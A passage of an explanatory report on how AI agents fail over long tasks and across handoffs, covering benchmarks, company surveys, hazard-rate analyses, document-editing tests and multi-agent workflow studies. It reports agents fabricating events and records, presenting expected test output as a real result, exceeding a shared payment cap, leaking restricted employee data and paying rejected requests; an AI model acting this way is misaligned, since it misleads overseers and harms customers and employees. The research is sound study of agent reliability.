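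The strangest episode began on the afternoon of 31 March:

1. Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs. Nobody of that name worked there.
2. A real Andon Labs employee pointed this out. Claudius replied with a threat to find another restocking service.
3. Overnight, it claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*.
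4. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.
5. Employees replied that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry parcels. Claudius then tried to send numerous emails to Anthropic's security team.
6. Its notes later recorded a meeting with security, at which it had supposedly learned that the whole thing was an April Fool's joke. No such meeting had taken place, but Claudius went back to running the shop.

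Claudius responded to each correction by making up something else, so the episode continued. Its notes were not a reliable record of what had happened, because they included a meeting that never took place. Anthropic said it did not know why the episode had started.

The shop did better in a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025. It used newer models and better tools, and loss-making weeks became rare. One of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Several changes came at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the newer models.

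### What the scores leave out

Partial credit can make unusable work look nearly finished. In Agents' Last Exam, Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9 per cent of the tasks but had an average score of 77.4 per cent. Even if every task it passed earned full marks, the tasks it failed averaged about 58 per cent. A set of accounts that is 58 per cent right may take longer to repair than to redo. WorkWorlds tasks have nine criteria on average, and an agent could meet eight of them and still produce an unusable report.

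A score also depends on who chose the test files. When Hua and Lian swapped one expert's selection for the other's, the success rate on the same task changed by 6.6 percentage points on average. A difference of that size between two agents tested on different files may therefore mean very little.

Simulated customers are easier to deal with than many real ones. In CRM-Agent-Bench, a language model plays the customer and sees only the agent's messages, not the records. If the agent says it has issued a refund but hasn't, the simulated customer can still leave satisfied. The final check on the records catches the missing refund, but the simulated customer never calls back a week later, disputes the charge or posts a complaint. The conversation can also run to 30 turns, which is longer than most people would tolerate with a support desk. The simulated customers in CRMArena-Pro were mostly accurate,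 with one clear mistake in the 20 conversations that the researchers checked, but the test did not measure how the agents handled people who gave up.

The tools in these simulations tend to be more dependable than those in a working company. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, classified 1,196 failures that developers had discussed publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. The most prominent problems arose while the agent was carrying out actions, and included failures of tools and outside services. Academic papers put more emphasis on planning and reasoning. Li and colleagues caution that developers may find tool failures easier to see and report. Even so, an agent that does well with simulated tools could do worse when a supplier's system changes without notice.

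Few of the tests measure harm to people outside the company. CRM-Agent-Bench fails an agent that alters another customer's record, but a small error in a loyalty balance and a large payment to the wrong person each count as one failed task. TheAgentCompany has no customers. The Remote Labor Index measures whether a client would accept the work, which leaves out the harm from hidden mistakes in accepted work.

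### What companies report

Surveys of companies could in principle supply what the tests lack. In July 2026, Harris Poll surveyed 685 chief information officers, the executives in charge of a firm's technology, in eight countries. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026), an article on the technology site TechRadar, reports that the rogue agents had affected the firms' business or customers. *AI-Agent sprawl*, an article from the Polish news outlet Wprost, gives the UK figure as 53 per cent, compared with 31 per cent across all the countries surveyed. It also points out that Dataiku, which commissioned the survey, sells tools for managing AI.

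The survey question was broader than the word "rogue" suggests. According to Gulf News' *Rapid rogue AI containment remains a challenge*, it asked about agents that had violated "business intent, policy or expectations" while working within their technical limits, which would include an agent that grants a refund one day after the deadline. Across all countries, 48 per cent of respondents said someone caught the incident before it affected customers, finances, compliance or operations, and 31 per cent said it had an impact. The UK's 53 per cent therefore includes incidents that never reached a customer.

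The UK sample may also be small. Dataiku's *The 7 Career-Making AI Decisions for CIOs in 2026* describes an earlier Harris Poll survey that included 75 UK executives, all at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. If the July survey had a similar number, the true figure could be anywhere from about 42 to 64 per cent, even with a random sample. If it also covered only companies of that size, its result would not be evidence about small firms.

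Executives can only report the incidents they know about, so a company with poor monitoring may report fewer than a careful one. According to Wprost, only 49 per cent of the UK firms could reconstruct what the offending agent had done. In the United Arab Emirates, 80 per cent of respondents had encountered such an agent but only 18 per cent reported an impact. The gap could reflect better supervision, less risky work or greater reluctance to admit to harm.

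*AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), an Economist Enterprise press release about a survey supported by the data-security company Rubrik, states that 98 per cent of organisations have had a disruptive incident involving an agent. Different samples could explain part of the gap between this figure and the other survey's 31 per cent, but different definitions of an incident probably explain more of it. Both surveys' sponsors sell products to companies that worry about such incidents.

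The Dataiku survey is reasonable evidence that many technology chiefs at large companies know of at least one agent that broke a policy and had some effect on the business. It cannot give an error rate, because each company counts once, however many agents it has and however many tasks they have handled. To estimate the risk of using an agent for refunds, a company would need to know how many refunds such agents had processed, how many were wrong and what each mistake cost.

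## How errors accumulate over a long task

A company that knows how often its agent gets a single step wrong still has to work out how often it gets a whole task wrong. Paying one refund may take five tool calls, while closing a month's accounts may take hundreds. According to a common argument, even small error rates make such long tasks likely to fail. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, it gets all n steps right with probability p^n. At 95 per cent per step, the chance of getting 20 steps right is 0.95^20, or 0.36.

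| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

To complete 50 steps without an error 99 per cent of the time, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.98 per cent per step, or one error in roughly 5,000 steps.

The multiplication is correct, but it fits a real agent only under four conditions:

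- Every step must be right for the task to succeed.
- An error at one step does not change the chance of an error at another.
- The chance of an error stays the same throughout the task.
- Nobody repairs an error, including the agent itself.

### Harmless errors and repairs

Many tasks tolerate some errors. An agent looking for a supplier's price can open the wrong web page, then go back and try another. An agent with 95 per cent success per step completes a 20-step task 74 per cent of the time if the task tolerates one error, but only 36 per cent of the time if it tolerates none. A single error can ruin other tasks. In the CRM-Agent-Bench run that left a customer with twice the correct loyalty points, the agent's only mistake was repeating a checkout.

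Correcting errors also raises the success rate. If the agent finds and corrects half of its errors, its effective error rate falls from 5 to 2.5 per cent per step, and its chance of completing 20 steps rises to 60 per cent. If it corrects nine errors in ten, the chance rises to 90 per cent.

Errors are easiest to fix when another system reports them. A payment system rejects an expired card, and a program with a typing mistake fails to run. But no system reports an error when an agent puts the wrong renewal date in a report. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, cites research showing that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves without outside evidence. Telling an agent to check its work is therefore likely to help less than giving it something to check the work against.

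### How one error leads to another

At each step, a language model's input usually includes text it has already produced. If an agent records a price of £450 as £540, it may then calculate the tax, discount and total from the wrong price. More generally, a model may also become more likely to make new mistakes when its input contains its own earlier ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2026) describe this effect, which researchers call self-conditioning, in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*.

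If every step must be right, a task fails at its first error, so the later errors that self-conditioning causes do not make success less likely than the formula predicts. For a given average error rate, more tasks are free of errors when the errors are clustered. Suppose one run in 20 goes wrong at every step and the other 19 are flawless. The average error rate is 5 per cent per step, but 95 per cent of the runs succeed.

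Self-conditioning can cause failure in a task that could have survived one error, or in which the agent might have recovered. It also makes failures worse, since someone may have to correct a dozen wrong entries instead of one.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, reports a test of nine models, most of them old or small. In the longer runs, average accuracy fell from 58 per cent in the first third of a run to 44 per cent in the last third. The cause is less certain, because in some tasks, such as repeatedly editing a short string of letters, one mistake makes the later answers wrong even if the model carries out every later edit correctly.

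Mittal's projections for longer tasks are not usable because they do not match the paper's stated method, which is to apply the formula p^n to an average success rate of 0.61 per step. For eight steps that gives 0.02, but the paper reports 0.42. Averaging separate projections for strong and weak models could produce a higher figure, but the paper does not describe doing this.

### Hazard rates and half-lives

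An agent's hazard rate is its chance of failing at the next moment of a task, given that it has not failed so far. The third condition of the compounding argument, that the chance of error stays constant, amounts to a constant hazard rate. Most of the evidence on this condition comes from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete.

METR times people on a set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, then runs agents on the same tasks. For each agent, it fits a curve of success rate against task length, measured by how long people take rather than how long the agent takes. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study, had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes.

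Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for this gap. If an agent that has not yet failed is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task (a constant hazard rate), its chance of success falls exponentially with the length of the task, and its 50 per cent horizon is its half-life. The chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h), where h is the half-life. Doubling the length therefore squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-day task has a 25 per cent chance of completing a two-day task.

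The model predicts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an 80 per cent horizon of about 19 minutes, fairly close to METR's 15, and a 99 per cent horizon of about 51 seconds. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which the agent must get right, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, their success rate would fall to about 6 per cent at 12 hours, but it was still above 20 per cent. People may be better at repairing their errors. Ord also pointed out that the human curve combines people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant hazard rate.

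In February 2026 Ord changed his mind about agents. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis of METR's data that used a Weibull curve, in which the chance of success is exp(−(t/s)^k). Here s sets the time scale, and k determines whether the hazard falls during the task (k below 1), stays constant (k equal to 1) or rises (k above 1). The estimates of k were about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people.

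The value of k matters most far from the 50 per cent horizon. An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes would complete about 6 per cent of four-hour tasks if its hazard were constant, but 20 per cent if k were 0.6. The lower k would make the agent less reliable on short tasks, reducing its 99 per cent horizon from 51 seconds to about 3.

METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives 99 per cent horizons about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that these horizons are deeply uncertain. A company that needs an agent to be right 99 times in 100 therefore cannot work out a safe task length from METR's 50 per cent figure.

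### What repeated runs can show

Each point on METR's curve comes from different tasks, so the curve does not track any single task over time. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that such curves cannot show whether the hazard falls as a task goes on.

An agent's hourly risk of failure can appear to fall as tasks get longer, even when the risk within each task is constant. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard, with a 50 per cent chance of failure in every hour of work, and half are easy, with a 10 per cent chance. The agent succeeds on 70 per cent of one-hour tasks, 53 per cent of two-hour tasks and 43 per cent of three-hour tasks. If all the tasks are treated as equally hard, these figures imply that the risk of failure falls from 30 per cent in the first hour to 24 per cent in the second and 19 per cent in the third. The apparent fall occurs because easy tasks make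 up a larger share of the successes as tasks get longer. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

Running each task twice provides the missing information. In the example, the agent succeeds both times on 25 per cent of the hard one-hour tasks and 81 per cent of the easy ones, an average of 53 per cent. That equals its success rate on a single two-hour task, as it must if the hazard is constant. If the hazard fell during a task, the agent would complete a two-hour task more often than it succeeded twice at a one-hour task, because the second hour would be safer than the first. If the hazard rose, it would complete the two-hour task less often. In Zhao's model, the chance of succeeding twice at length t equals the chance of succeeding once at length 2^(1/k) × t, where k describes how the hazard changes within a task.

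Zhao applied this test to two public releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks, and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. Comparing runs from different batches pointed to a rising hazard for the five leading models in the older release and for three of the five leading models that could be compared this way in the newer one. But when Zhao used all pairs of runs and kept only the tasks on which people had actually been timed, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise.

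These results depend on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data. Attempts at the same task must be independent once its difficulty is taken into account, and the mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length. A one-hour task must also behave like the first hour of a longer one. If long tasks are harder for agents per minute of human work, the test can indicate a rising hazard even when no error has caused another. AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding, and Zhao reports checking the proofs and results.

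The proof about the curves is more secure than the reanalysis because it rests on classical results in statistics. The proof removes the main support for the idea that an agent becomes safer once it has worked well for an hour. To settle the question, researchers would have to stop the same task at several lengths and repeat each version many times.

The gap between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons does not depend on this dispute, and it has persisted in newer models. Zhao estimates that the 80 per cent horizon is at most a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon for 19 of 20 models in METR's newer release.

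### Success rates on longer tasks

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten openly available models on 396 tasks that would take a person anywhere from less than five minutes to more than two hours. Each model attempted each task three times with each of two harnesses, for a total of 23,392 runs. With the simpler harness, the average success rate was 76.3 per cent on short tasks, 59.8 per cent on medium tasks, 50.5 per cent on long tasks and 52.1 per cent on very long tasks.

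The small rise at the end shows that human working time is an imperfect measure of how much an agent has to do. Agents' average partial-credit score for programming fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing. In a pilot study, document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for programming tasks of similar length. A company estimating the risk of a long task would therefore do better to count the agent's steps than the hours a person would need.

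The three best models completed about 93 per cent of the short tasks and about 80 per cent of the very long ones, while Mistral Nemo, a much smaller model, fell from 53.5 to 8.1 per cent. The second harness let agents save notes for later steps, but this did not improve any of the ten models' partial-credit scores on long tasks.

Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than simple compounding predicts, but they illustrate this with only two models. They square a model's success rate on short tasks to predict its rate on medium tasks, and raise it to the fourth power for long tasks. Of all ten models, six did worse than predicted on medium tasks, some only narrowly, but eight did better than predicted on long ones.

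They attribute the faster decline to agents that persist in an error after making it. They point out that GLM-4.5 Air, one of the stronger models, ended 25 per cent of its very long runs before completing the first subtask, compared with 1 per cent of its short runs. But a run that fails at the first subtask has had little time to accumulate errors, so very long tasks may be harder from the start.

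### Damage to a document over repeated edits

*DELEGATE-52* tests accumulation more directly by having a model edit the same document repeatedly. To build it, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026, *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*) collected real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and sheet music. For each document, they wrote five to ten pairs of instructions, with the second in each pair reversing the first.

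One document is the accounting ledger of a non-profit organisation. The model splits it into separate files by type of expense, then merges them in a new session into one ledger in date order. If the model makes no errors, the result matches the original, so the researchers can measure the damage without writing a correct answer for every edit. Ten such round trips make 20 interactions. The simulated user never checks the work along the way.

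For each field, a program extracts the document's contents and compares them with the original. It ignores changes that do not affect the meaning, such as writing 200 grams of butter as 0.2 kilograms, but penalises a change from 200 to 800 grams. In the main experiment, the model received the document along with related files it did not need, and wrote out the edited version without using tools.

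All 19 models damaged the documents. After 20 interactions, the three strongest had lost an average of 25 points out of 100, and the average across all the models was about 50. The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest tended to keep it but introduce errors, which a reader may find harder to notice than a missing page.

If each round trip of two interactions did the same proportional damage, the score after two interactions would predict the score after 20. A model that scored 96.8 per cent after one round trip, for example, would score 0.968^10, or 72 per cent, after ten. The table compares these predictions with the actual scores.

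| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Prediction for 20 | Actual score after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 55 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 56 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | Less than 1 | 14.7 |

All 19 models finished above the prediction. One likely reason is that the averages mix easy fields with hard ones. On Python code, 17 of the models preserved the document almost perfectly, so there was little damage to compound. Another is that a model cannot lose the same passage twice.

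Two models with similar scores early on can have very different scores later. After two interactions, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 91.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 91.1. After 20, GPT-5 scored 48.3 and Kimi scored 64.1. A company that ran only a short trial would have had no reason to prefer Kimi.

Individual documents also declined less steadily than the averages did. Models often completed a round trip with almost no damage, then lost 10 points or more in the next. These large losses account for about 80 per cent of the total damage. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one in 38 per cent of its runs. Someone who checked a few early edits could easily conclude that the rest did not need checking.

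In each of the first seven round trips, about 5 to 7 per cent of the Gemini runs that had not yet had a large loss had their first one. In the last three, the rate was about 2 per cent. This drop does not show that the model had become more reliable. Most documents had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so the later round trips often repeated edits that the model had already completed without a large loss.

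Laban and colleagues also tested some of OpenAI's models under different conditions. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) but 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Removing the unneeded files raised its final score from 71.5 to 77.8. When the researchers extended the test to 100 interactions, its score fell below 60 and was still declining.

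The models in the main experiment had no tools, so they were not agents in the full sense. The researchers therefore also gave four OpenAI models a basic harness that let them read and write files and run code. Their final scores were about 6 points lower on average than without tools, and GPT-5.4's was 3 points lower. A better harness might reverse this result, for example by changing only the relevant lines instead of rewriting the whole file. Many companies would also keep earlier versions of a document, which the models in the test could not consult.

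The 25-point loss may also overstate the damage that current models would do. GPT-5.4, one of the newest models in the test, dates from March 2026, and the scores of OpenAI's models had risen from 14.7 to 71.5 in the previous 16 months. Snorkel AI has since used newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, to test how code quality degrades in software written with AI. On the strictest measure, the leading models solved only about 14 to 16 per cent of the checkpoints. But those results concern code, and an overall success rate does not measure how much damage builds up from one edit to the next.

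### Voting on every step

Errors need not accumulate if the system catches them at each step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models that tried to write out the whole solution had usually failed beyond five or six disks, or about 60 moves.

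The researchers' system, MAKER, makes a separate request to a language model for each move:

1. The model receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It does not see the rest of the history.
2. It returns the next move and the resulting position.
3. The system discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format.
4. It repeats the request until one answer is three votes ahead of every other answer, then uses the resulting position for the next move.

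If each answer is right with probability p, there is only one competing wrong answer, and the winner needs a lead of k votes, then the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). With p = 0.95 and a lead of three votes, this is about 99.985 per cent. An agent's chance of completing 20 steps would then rise from 36 per cent to 99.7 per cent, and it would need about 3.3 answers per step on average.

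MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive model. Without voting, an error rate of even one in 1,000 moves would have made success practically impossible. The required lead in votes grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per step.

Voting works only if different answers tend not to share the same mistake. When the researchers ran a random sample of 10,000 moves twice, no move went wrong both times. Some moves were still unusually difficult, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for shorter ones. Discarding long and badly formatted answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

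The puzzle was also unusually well suited to the method. The researchers supplied the strategy and defined every step in advance. The position of the disks contained all the information the model needed, and a program could check whether two answers matched. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary software can solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether a model could follow clear instructions over a very long task.

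Each vote also has to cover a small piece of work. If the model has to plan many moves at once, two of its answers rarely match in full, and the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per answer. Rewriting a whole ledger would be too large a step, so a company would have to divide the work into individual entries, then confirm that the combined result was still correct.

Some office work meets these conditions. If an agent is copying the totals from 10,000 invoices into a spreadsheet, the system can request several readings of each total and compare them before recording anything. Deciding whether a customer deserves an exception to the refund policy is less suitable, because the facts may be incomplete and two sensible replies may differ. Voting also cannot supply missing information. In the simulated sales office described earlier, the summary omitted the limits of the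 finance manager's support, so repeated requests based on that summary could easily have produced the same wrong status. The vote also has to take place before the action, so a system handling a refund must compare the proposed refunds before it pays one.

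## How errors pass between agents, records and staff

Voting can remove an agent's random slips, but an agent also works from whatever other agents and people have written, and some of that may be wrong. Propagation is the passage of an error across a handoff, from one agent or person to the next. Suppose a customer record wrongly lists a discount request as reviewed, and a second agent reads the record before writing to the sales team. Four things can happen to the error:

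- The agent amplifies it by writing that the company has approved the discount.
- The agent passes it on unchanged by repeating that someone has reviewed the request.
- The agent weakens it by writing that someone may have reviewed the request, but that it still needs approval.
- The agent corrects it by asking the pricing committee, which has no application on file, and fixing the record.

An agent can also amplify an error without changing a word, by copying it into a document that more people read or trust.

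Ma and colleagues, who built the simulated sales office described earlier, count a handoff as contributing to an error only if it changes the error's content, status, reach or consequences, or lets the error through where it should have been checked. If one agent invents a figure and the next repeats it with its source and caveats intact, only the first agent is at fault. If a form then lists the figure as verified, the handoff has contributed to the error.

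### How handoffs make errors worse

Summaries often lose qualifications, and a series of small changes can produce a false statement. In an illustration from Ma and colleagues, a legal team thinks something is probably acceptable under two conditions. This becomes "Legal is comfortable" and then "Legal approved", which is false.

A form can turn an uncertain status into a definite one. In the sales office, none of the four values in the record's status field fits the request, so the agent must choose one that overstates or understates the request's status.

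Later readers of a message or record may treat its contents as fact. In one set of logs from a programming system, an agent could not run a test because a software library was missing. Its message mentioned this but also included the output it expected from the test. The planning agent took the expected output for a real result and declared the repair verified.

Several reports can look like independent confirmation when they all rest on one source. Suppose three departments approve a supplier, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If their mistakes are independent, all three are wrong in one case in 1,000. But if all three rely on the same dashboard, and it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, they are all wrong in one case in ten.

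Ma and colleagues did not build a workflow to test this last mechanism, but they ran an AI auditor on 100 logs from other researchers' systems, and it reported examples. In one, a program gave arbitrary scores to the options in a multiple-choice question, which settled the answer in advance. A second agent ran the program and returned its result, and the final answer cited the agents' agreement as support. A separate program confirmed that the auditor's quotations matched the logs, but this does not show that its interpretations were right.

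### The discount workflow, stage by stage

The discount workflow shows where such errors begin. Ma and colleagues ran it 150 times, using ten models under five sets of conditions. At the start, the finance manager only tentatively supported the request, and nobody had made a decision or applied to the pricing committee. Another model then checked each document against the true state of the request and had to quote the passage behind each verdict.

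| Document, first round | Manager's tentativeness misstated | Decision misstated | Submission misstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal summary | 93.8% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Customer record | 54.9% | 28.7% | 10.0% |
| Sales forecast | 54.5% | 25.3% | 10.1% |
| Draft email | 37.0% | 22.0% | 16.8% |
| Final email | 36.0% | 25.0% | 22.2% |

The deal summary almost never misstated the decision, but it nearly always left out that the support was tentative and personal, and the next agents had no access to the meeting transcript. Misstatements became common one step later, in the customer record. The error first appeared in the customer record in 41 runs, in the second round's deal summary in 15 and in the draft email in nine. A check that looked only for false statements would have passed nearly every summary, including those that led to false records.

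The scope of the request survived well and was wrong in at most 3.3 per cent of documents at any stage. The agents could therefore pass on the substance of the request while losing track of who had agreed to it and how firmly.

In a second round of updates, 39.6 per cent of deal summaries misstated the decision. One likely reason is that the agent was now summarising documents that already contained errors. However, only about 100 of the 150 runs produced second-round documents that could be scored, and those runs may have differed from the rest.

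When documents disagreed, agents tended to rely on the more definite one. In 50 runs, an agent had to combine a customer record and a deal summary that conflicted. It chose the version closer to a commitment in 41 runs and the more cautious version in nine. It never reported the conflict, although doing so would have let a person settle it.

Later agents still stopped many errors. Information went wrong at some handoff in 96 runs, but in 60 of these the error did not reach the customer. The sales agent, which decides whether to send the email, stopped the error in 35 of the 60, and the drafting step stopped it in another 16. That leaves 36 runs, two fewer than the 38 that ended in a wrong email, and Ma and colleagues do not explain the difference.

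Some of this apparent safety came from sending fewer emails. The table gives the results for four of the five conditions, with 30 runs each.

| Condition | Emails sent | Wrong emails | Share of sent emails that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21 | 9 | 43% |
| No time pressure | 13 | 5 | 38% |
| Four extra fields in the customer record | 25 | 12 | 48% |
| Prefer the less definite version when documents conflict | 21 | 5 | 24% |

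Removing the time pressure cut the number of wrong emails almost in half, but mainly because agents held more emails back. The rule to prefer the less definite version cut wrong emails by the same amount without lowering the number sent. With so few runs, much of these differences could be due to chance.

The number of wrong emails rose when the form had extra fields for details about the approver, which suggests that the narrow status field was not the whole problem. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents may have taken the filled-in approval fields as evidence of a completed review, and agents did contact the approver least often in this condition. A difference of three runs is too small to be conclusive, but the result shows that a more detailed form is not a dependable remedy.

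The fifth condition required a status query to every role, including the approver, whenever someone mentioned a large discount. The approver became involved in 29 of 30 runs, but seven emails were still wrong, because a correct reply does not change documents that agents have already written. An old document can also understate how far a request has progressed. In one of these runs, the committee's agent approved the discount and told the account owner directly. Two steps later, a summary listed the committee as not yet contacted. The account owner held the email and applied again, and the approver replied that it had already approved an identical request.

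### Payments, private data and contract reviews

A second workflow by Ma and colleagues can fail even when every record is accurate, whereas in the discount workflow at least one document contains a false statement. Five service agents deal in turn with the same customer, who asks each for compensation without mentioning earlier payments. Each agent may pay up to $20 without approval, but company policy limits the customer to $40 a quarter.

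In 47 of 60 runs, the agents broke the $40 total limit through payments that were each within the $20 limit per payment. In one run, three payments had already brought the total to $40. The billing agent read that total and paid another $10. The service-recovery agent then read the new total of $50 and paid $15. In 33 of the 48 runs that exceeded the $40 limit in any way, the agent that crossed it could see the earlier total. Only one agent in the 48 runs explicitly acknowledged the limit.

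The simulation gave the agents strong reasons to pay. Larger payments automatically raised their customer-satisfaction scores, while checking the payment history took most of the time allowed for some tickets. The message system also blocked agents from telling one another about past compensation, and no software enforced the cap. The result therefore shows the risk of setting shared limits only in a handbook, but it is weak evidence of how often agents in real companies overpay.

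In a third workflow, an employee asks an assistant an ordinary planning question, and the assistant passes it to a specialist agent in human resources, finance or security. The specialist can open the full record, including fields the employee is not allowed to see, but the request does not include the employee's permissions. Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of 90 runs.

That count comes from a language model acting as judge. A search for the exact restricted values found only 32 cases, because agents often paraphrased them, for example by giving a confidential budget variance as a rounded percentage. The model's count is more credible, since a separate search for a fixed list of telltale phrases found 64 of the 70 cases.

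The assistant passed on restricted information in 70 of the 73 runs in which specialists disclosed it. The specialists could ask who the requester was and what that person was allowed to see, but they asked questions in only six runs, always after opening the record and always about business matters. They protected some information by default. No specialist revealed an employee's pay, but performance ratings leaked in 21 of the 30 human-resources runs, so a company that tested only for leaked salaries would have found no problem.

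The fourth workflow sends a contract to one of three reviewing agents. Only the legal agent can read the company policies needed to spot the most serious defect, a clause about where a supplier may store data. The coordinating agent chooses a reviewer based on the agents' self-reported ability and speed. In 149 of 240 runs, it chose an agent other than the legal agent. The legal agent caught the clause in 84.1 per cent of its reviews, compared with 35.4 per cent for the general analyst, which did most of the reviews.

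The next handoff hid the mistake because the coordinator summarised the review in a template with no space for the reviewer's identity. That information reached the approving agent in only nine of 240 runs. Without it, the approver could not tell a legal review from a general one. Other safeguards still limited the damage, and the defect went through to approval with every warning lost in only six runs. When Ma and colleagues relaxed the deadline, the share of misrouted contracts fell from 77 to 20 per cent.

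### Repairing the handoffs

Ma and colleagues then used AI agents to diagnose a failure in each workflow, change the software and review the change, and ran each repaired workflow 20 times. (A fifth workflow, on deference to senior staff, had no failures in its retest.)

| Workflow | Original failures | Repair | Failures in retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount email | 38 of 150 | A stricter check before sending | 3 of 20 |
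| Compensation | 47 of 60 | The payment system checks the customer's total | 0 of 20 |
| Private data | 70 of 90 | The request carries the employee's identity and permitted fields | 0 of 20 |
| Contract review | 149 of 240 | Nobody can sign without a legal review tied to that contract | 0 of 20 |

The three successful repairs in the table attach the missing information or limit to the action. For example, the payment system adds up all earlier payments before it releases another, so an agent no longer has to check the history. The discount repair left the conflicting documents in place and asked the sales agent to be more careful at the end. In the three remaining failures, an old summary replaced a later, genuine approval, or an earlier document had overstated the progress of an unapproved request. The workflow still had no single official record of the decision that every document had to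 match.

The retests are limited evidence that the repairs work. Even with no failures in 20 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 16 per cent. All the retests used one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not among the ten in the original email, disclosure or routing experiments, so its failure rate before those repairs is unknown. With the repaired email workflow, it sent wrong emails in 15 per cent of runs. Two related OpenAI models had done so in 13 and 20 per cent of the original runs, so it is unclear whether the repair reduced wrong emails. However, the repaired workflow sent an email in every run, while agents in the original experiment had often withheld theirs.

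The tests also provided little evidence of whether the repaired workflows remained useful. Every contract in the retest was defective, so a system that refused to sign anything would have scored perfectly. In the private-data workflow, an answer counted as useful if it contained at least one relevant keyword.

Closing one route also left others open. In some compensation retests, the finance agent rejected a request, but a different service agent then paid it under its own authority. The new check did not stop the payment because the total stayed below $40.

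### How the structure of a system matters

Whether later agents catch an error depends partly on who reads whose work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four ways of organising several:

- Independent agents work separately, and the system joins their answers without comparing them.
- Under a coordinator, one agent assigns the work and checks what comes back.
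- In a decentralised group, agents debate with one another as equals.
- A hybrid has a coordinator but also lets agents talk among themselves.

The researchers gave each arrangement the same tools, prompts and overall computing budget, and tested them on six benchmarks, including financial analysis, programming, common business tasks and planning in the game Minecraft. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the most recent were from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

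The paper's best-known result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator. The factors for decentralised and hybrid arrangements were 7.8 and 5.1. Each factor estimates, from the text the agents generated during a task, how much extra work their coordination failures caused. A factor of 17.2 therefore doesn't mean that a customer of independent agents would get 17 times as many wrong answers.

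Kim and colleagues also compare final results by dividing the share of tasks a group fails by the share a single agent fails. They put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. According to their average success rates, a single agent failed 53.4 per cent of tasks and independent agents failed 63.0 per cent, a ratio of 1.18. Agents under a coordinator failed 53.7 per cent, almost the same as a single agent, but took nearly four times as many turns.

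The 2026 revision of the paper, which covers 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, also tests whether the larger factors help to predict success after controlling for other features of the system. It finds no clear evidence that they do. The coefficient is 0.014 (95 per cent interval −0.047 to 0.074), so the data fit a small harmful effect, a small helpful one or none. The paper attributes the differences in performance more to coordination overhead than to the spread of errors.

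This does not prove that propagation is harmless, because the analysis had little chance of separating the effect of error amplification from those of measures such as overhead and efficiency. It covered only five arrangements, and each arrangement has one value per measure for all six benchmarks. One related term did remain significant, in that higher amplification went with worse results on tasks that a single agent already did well.

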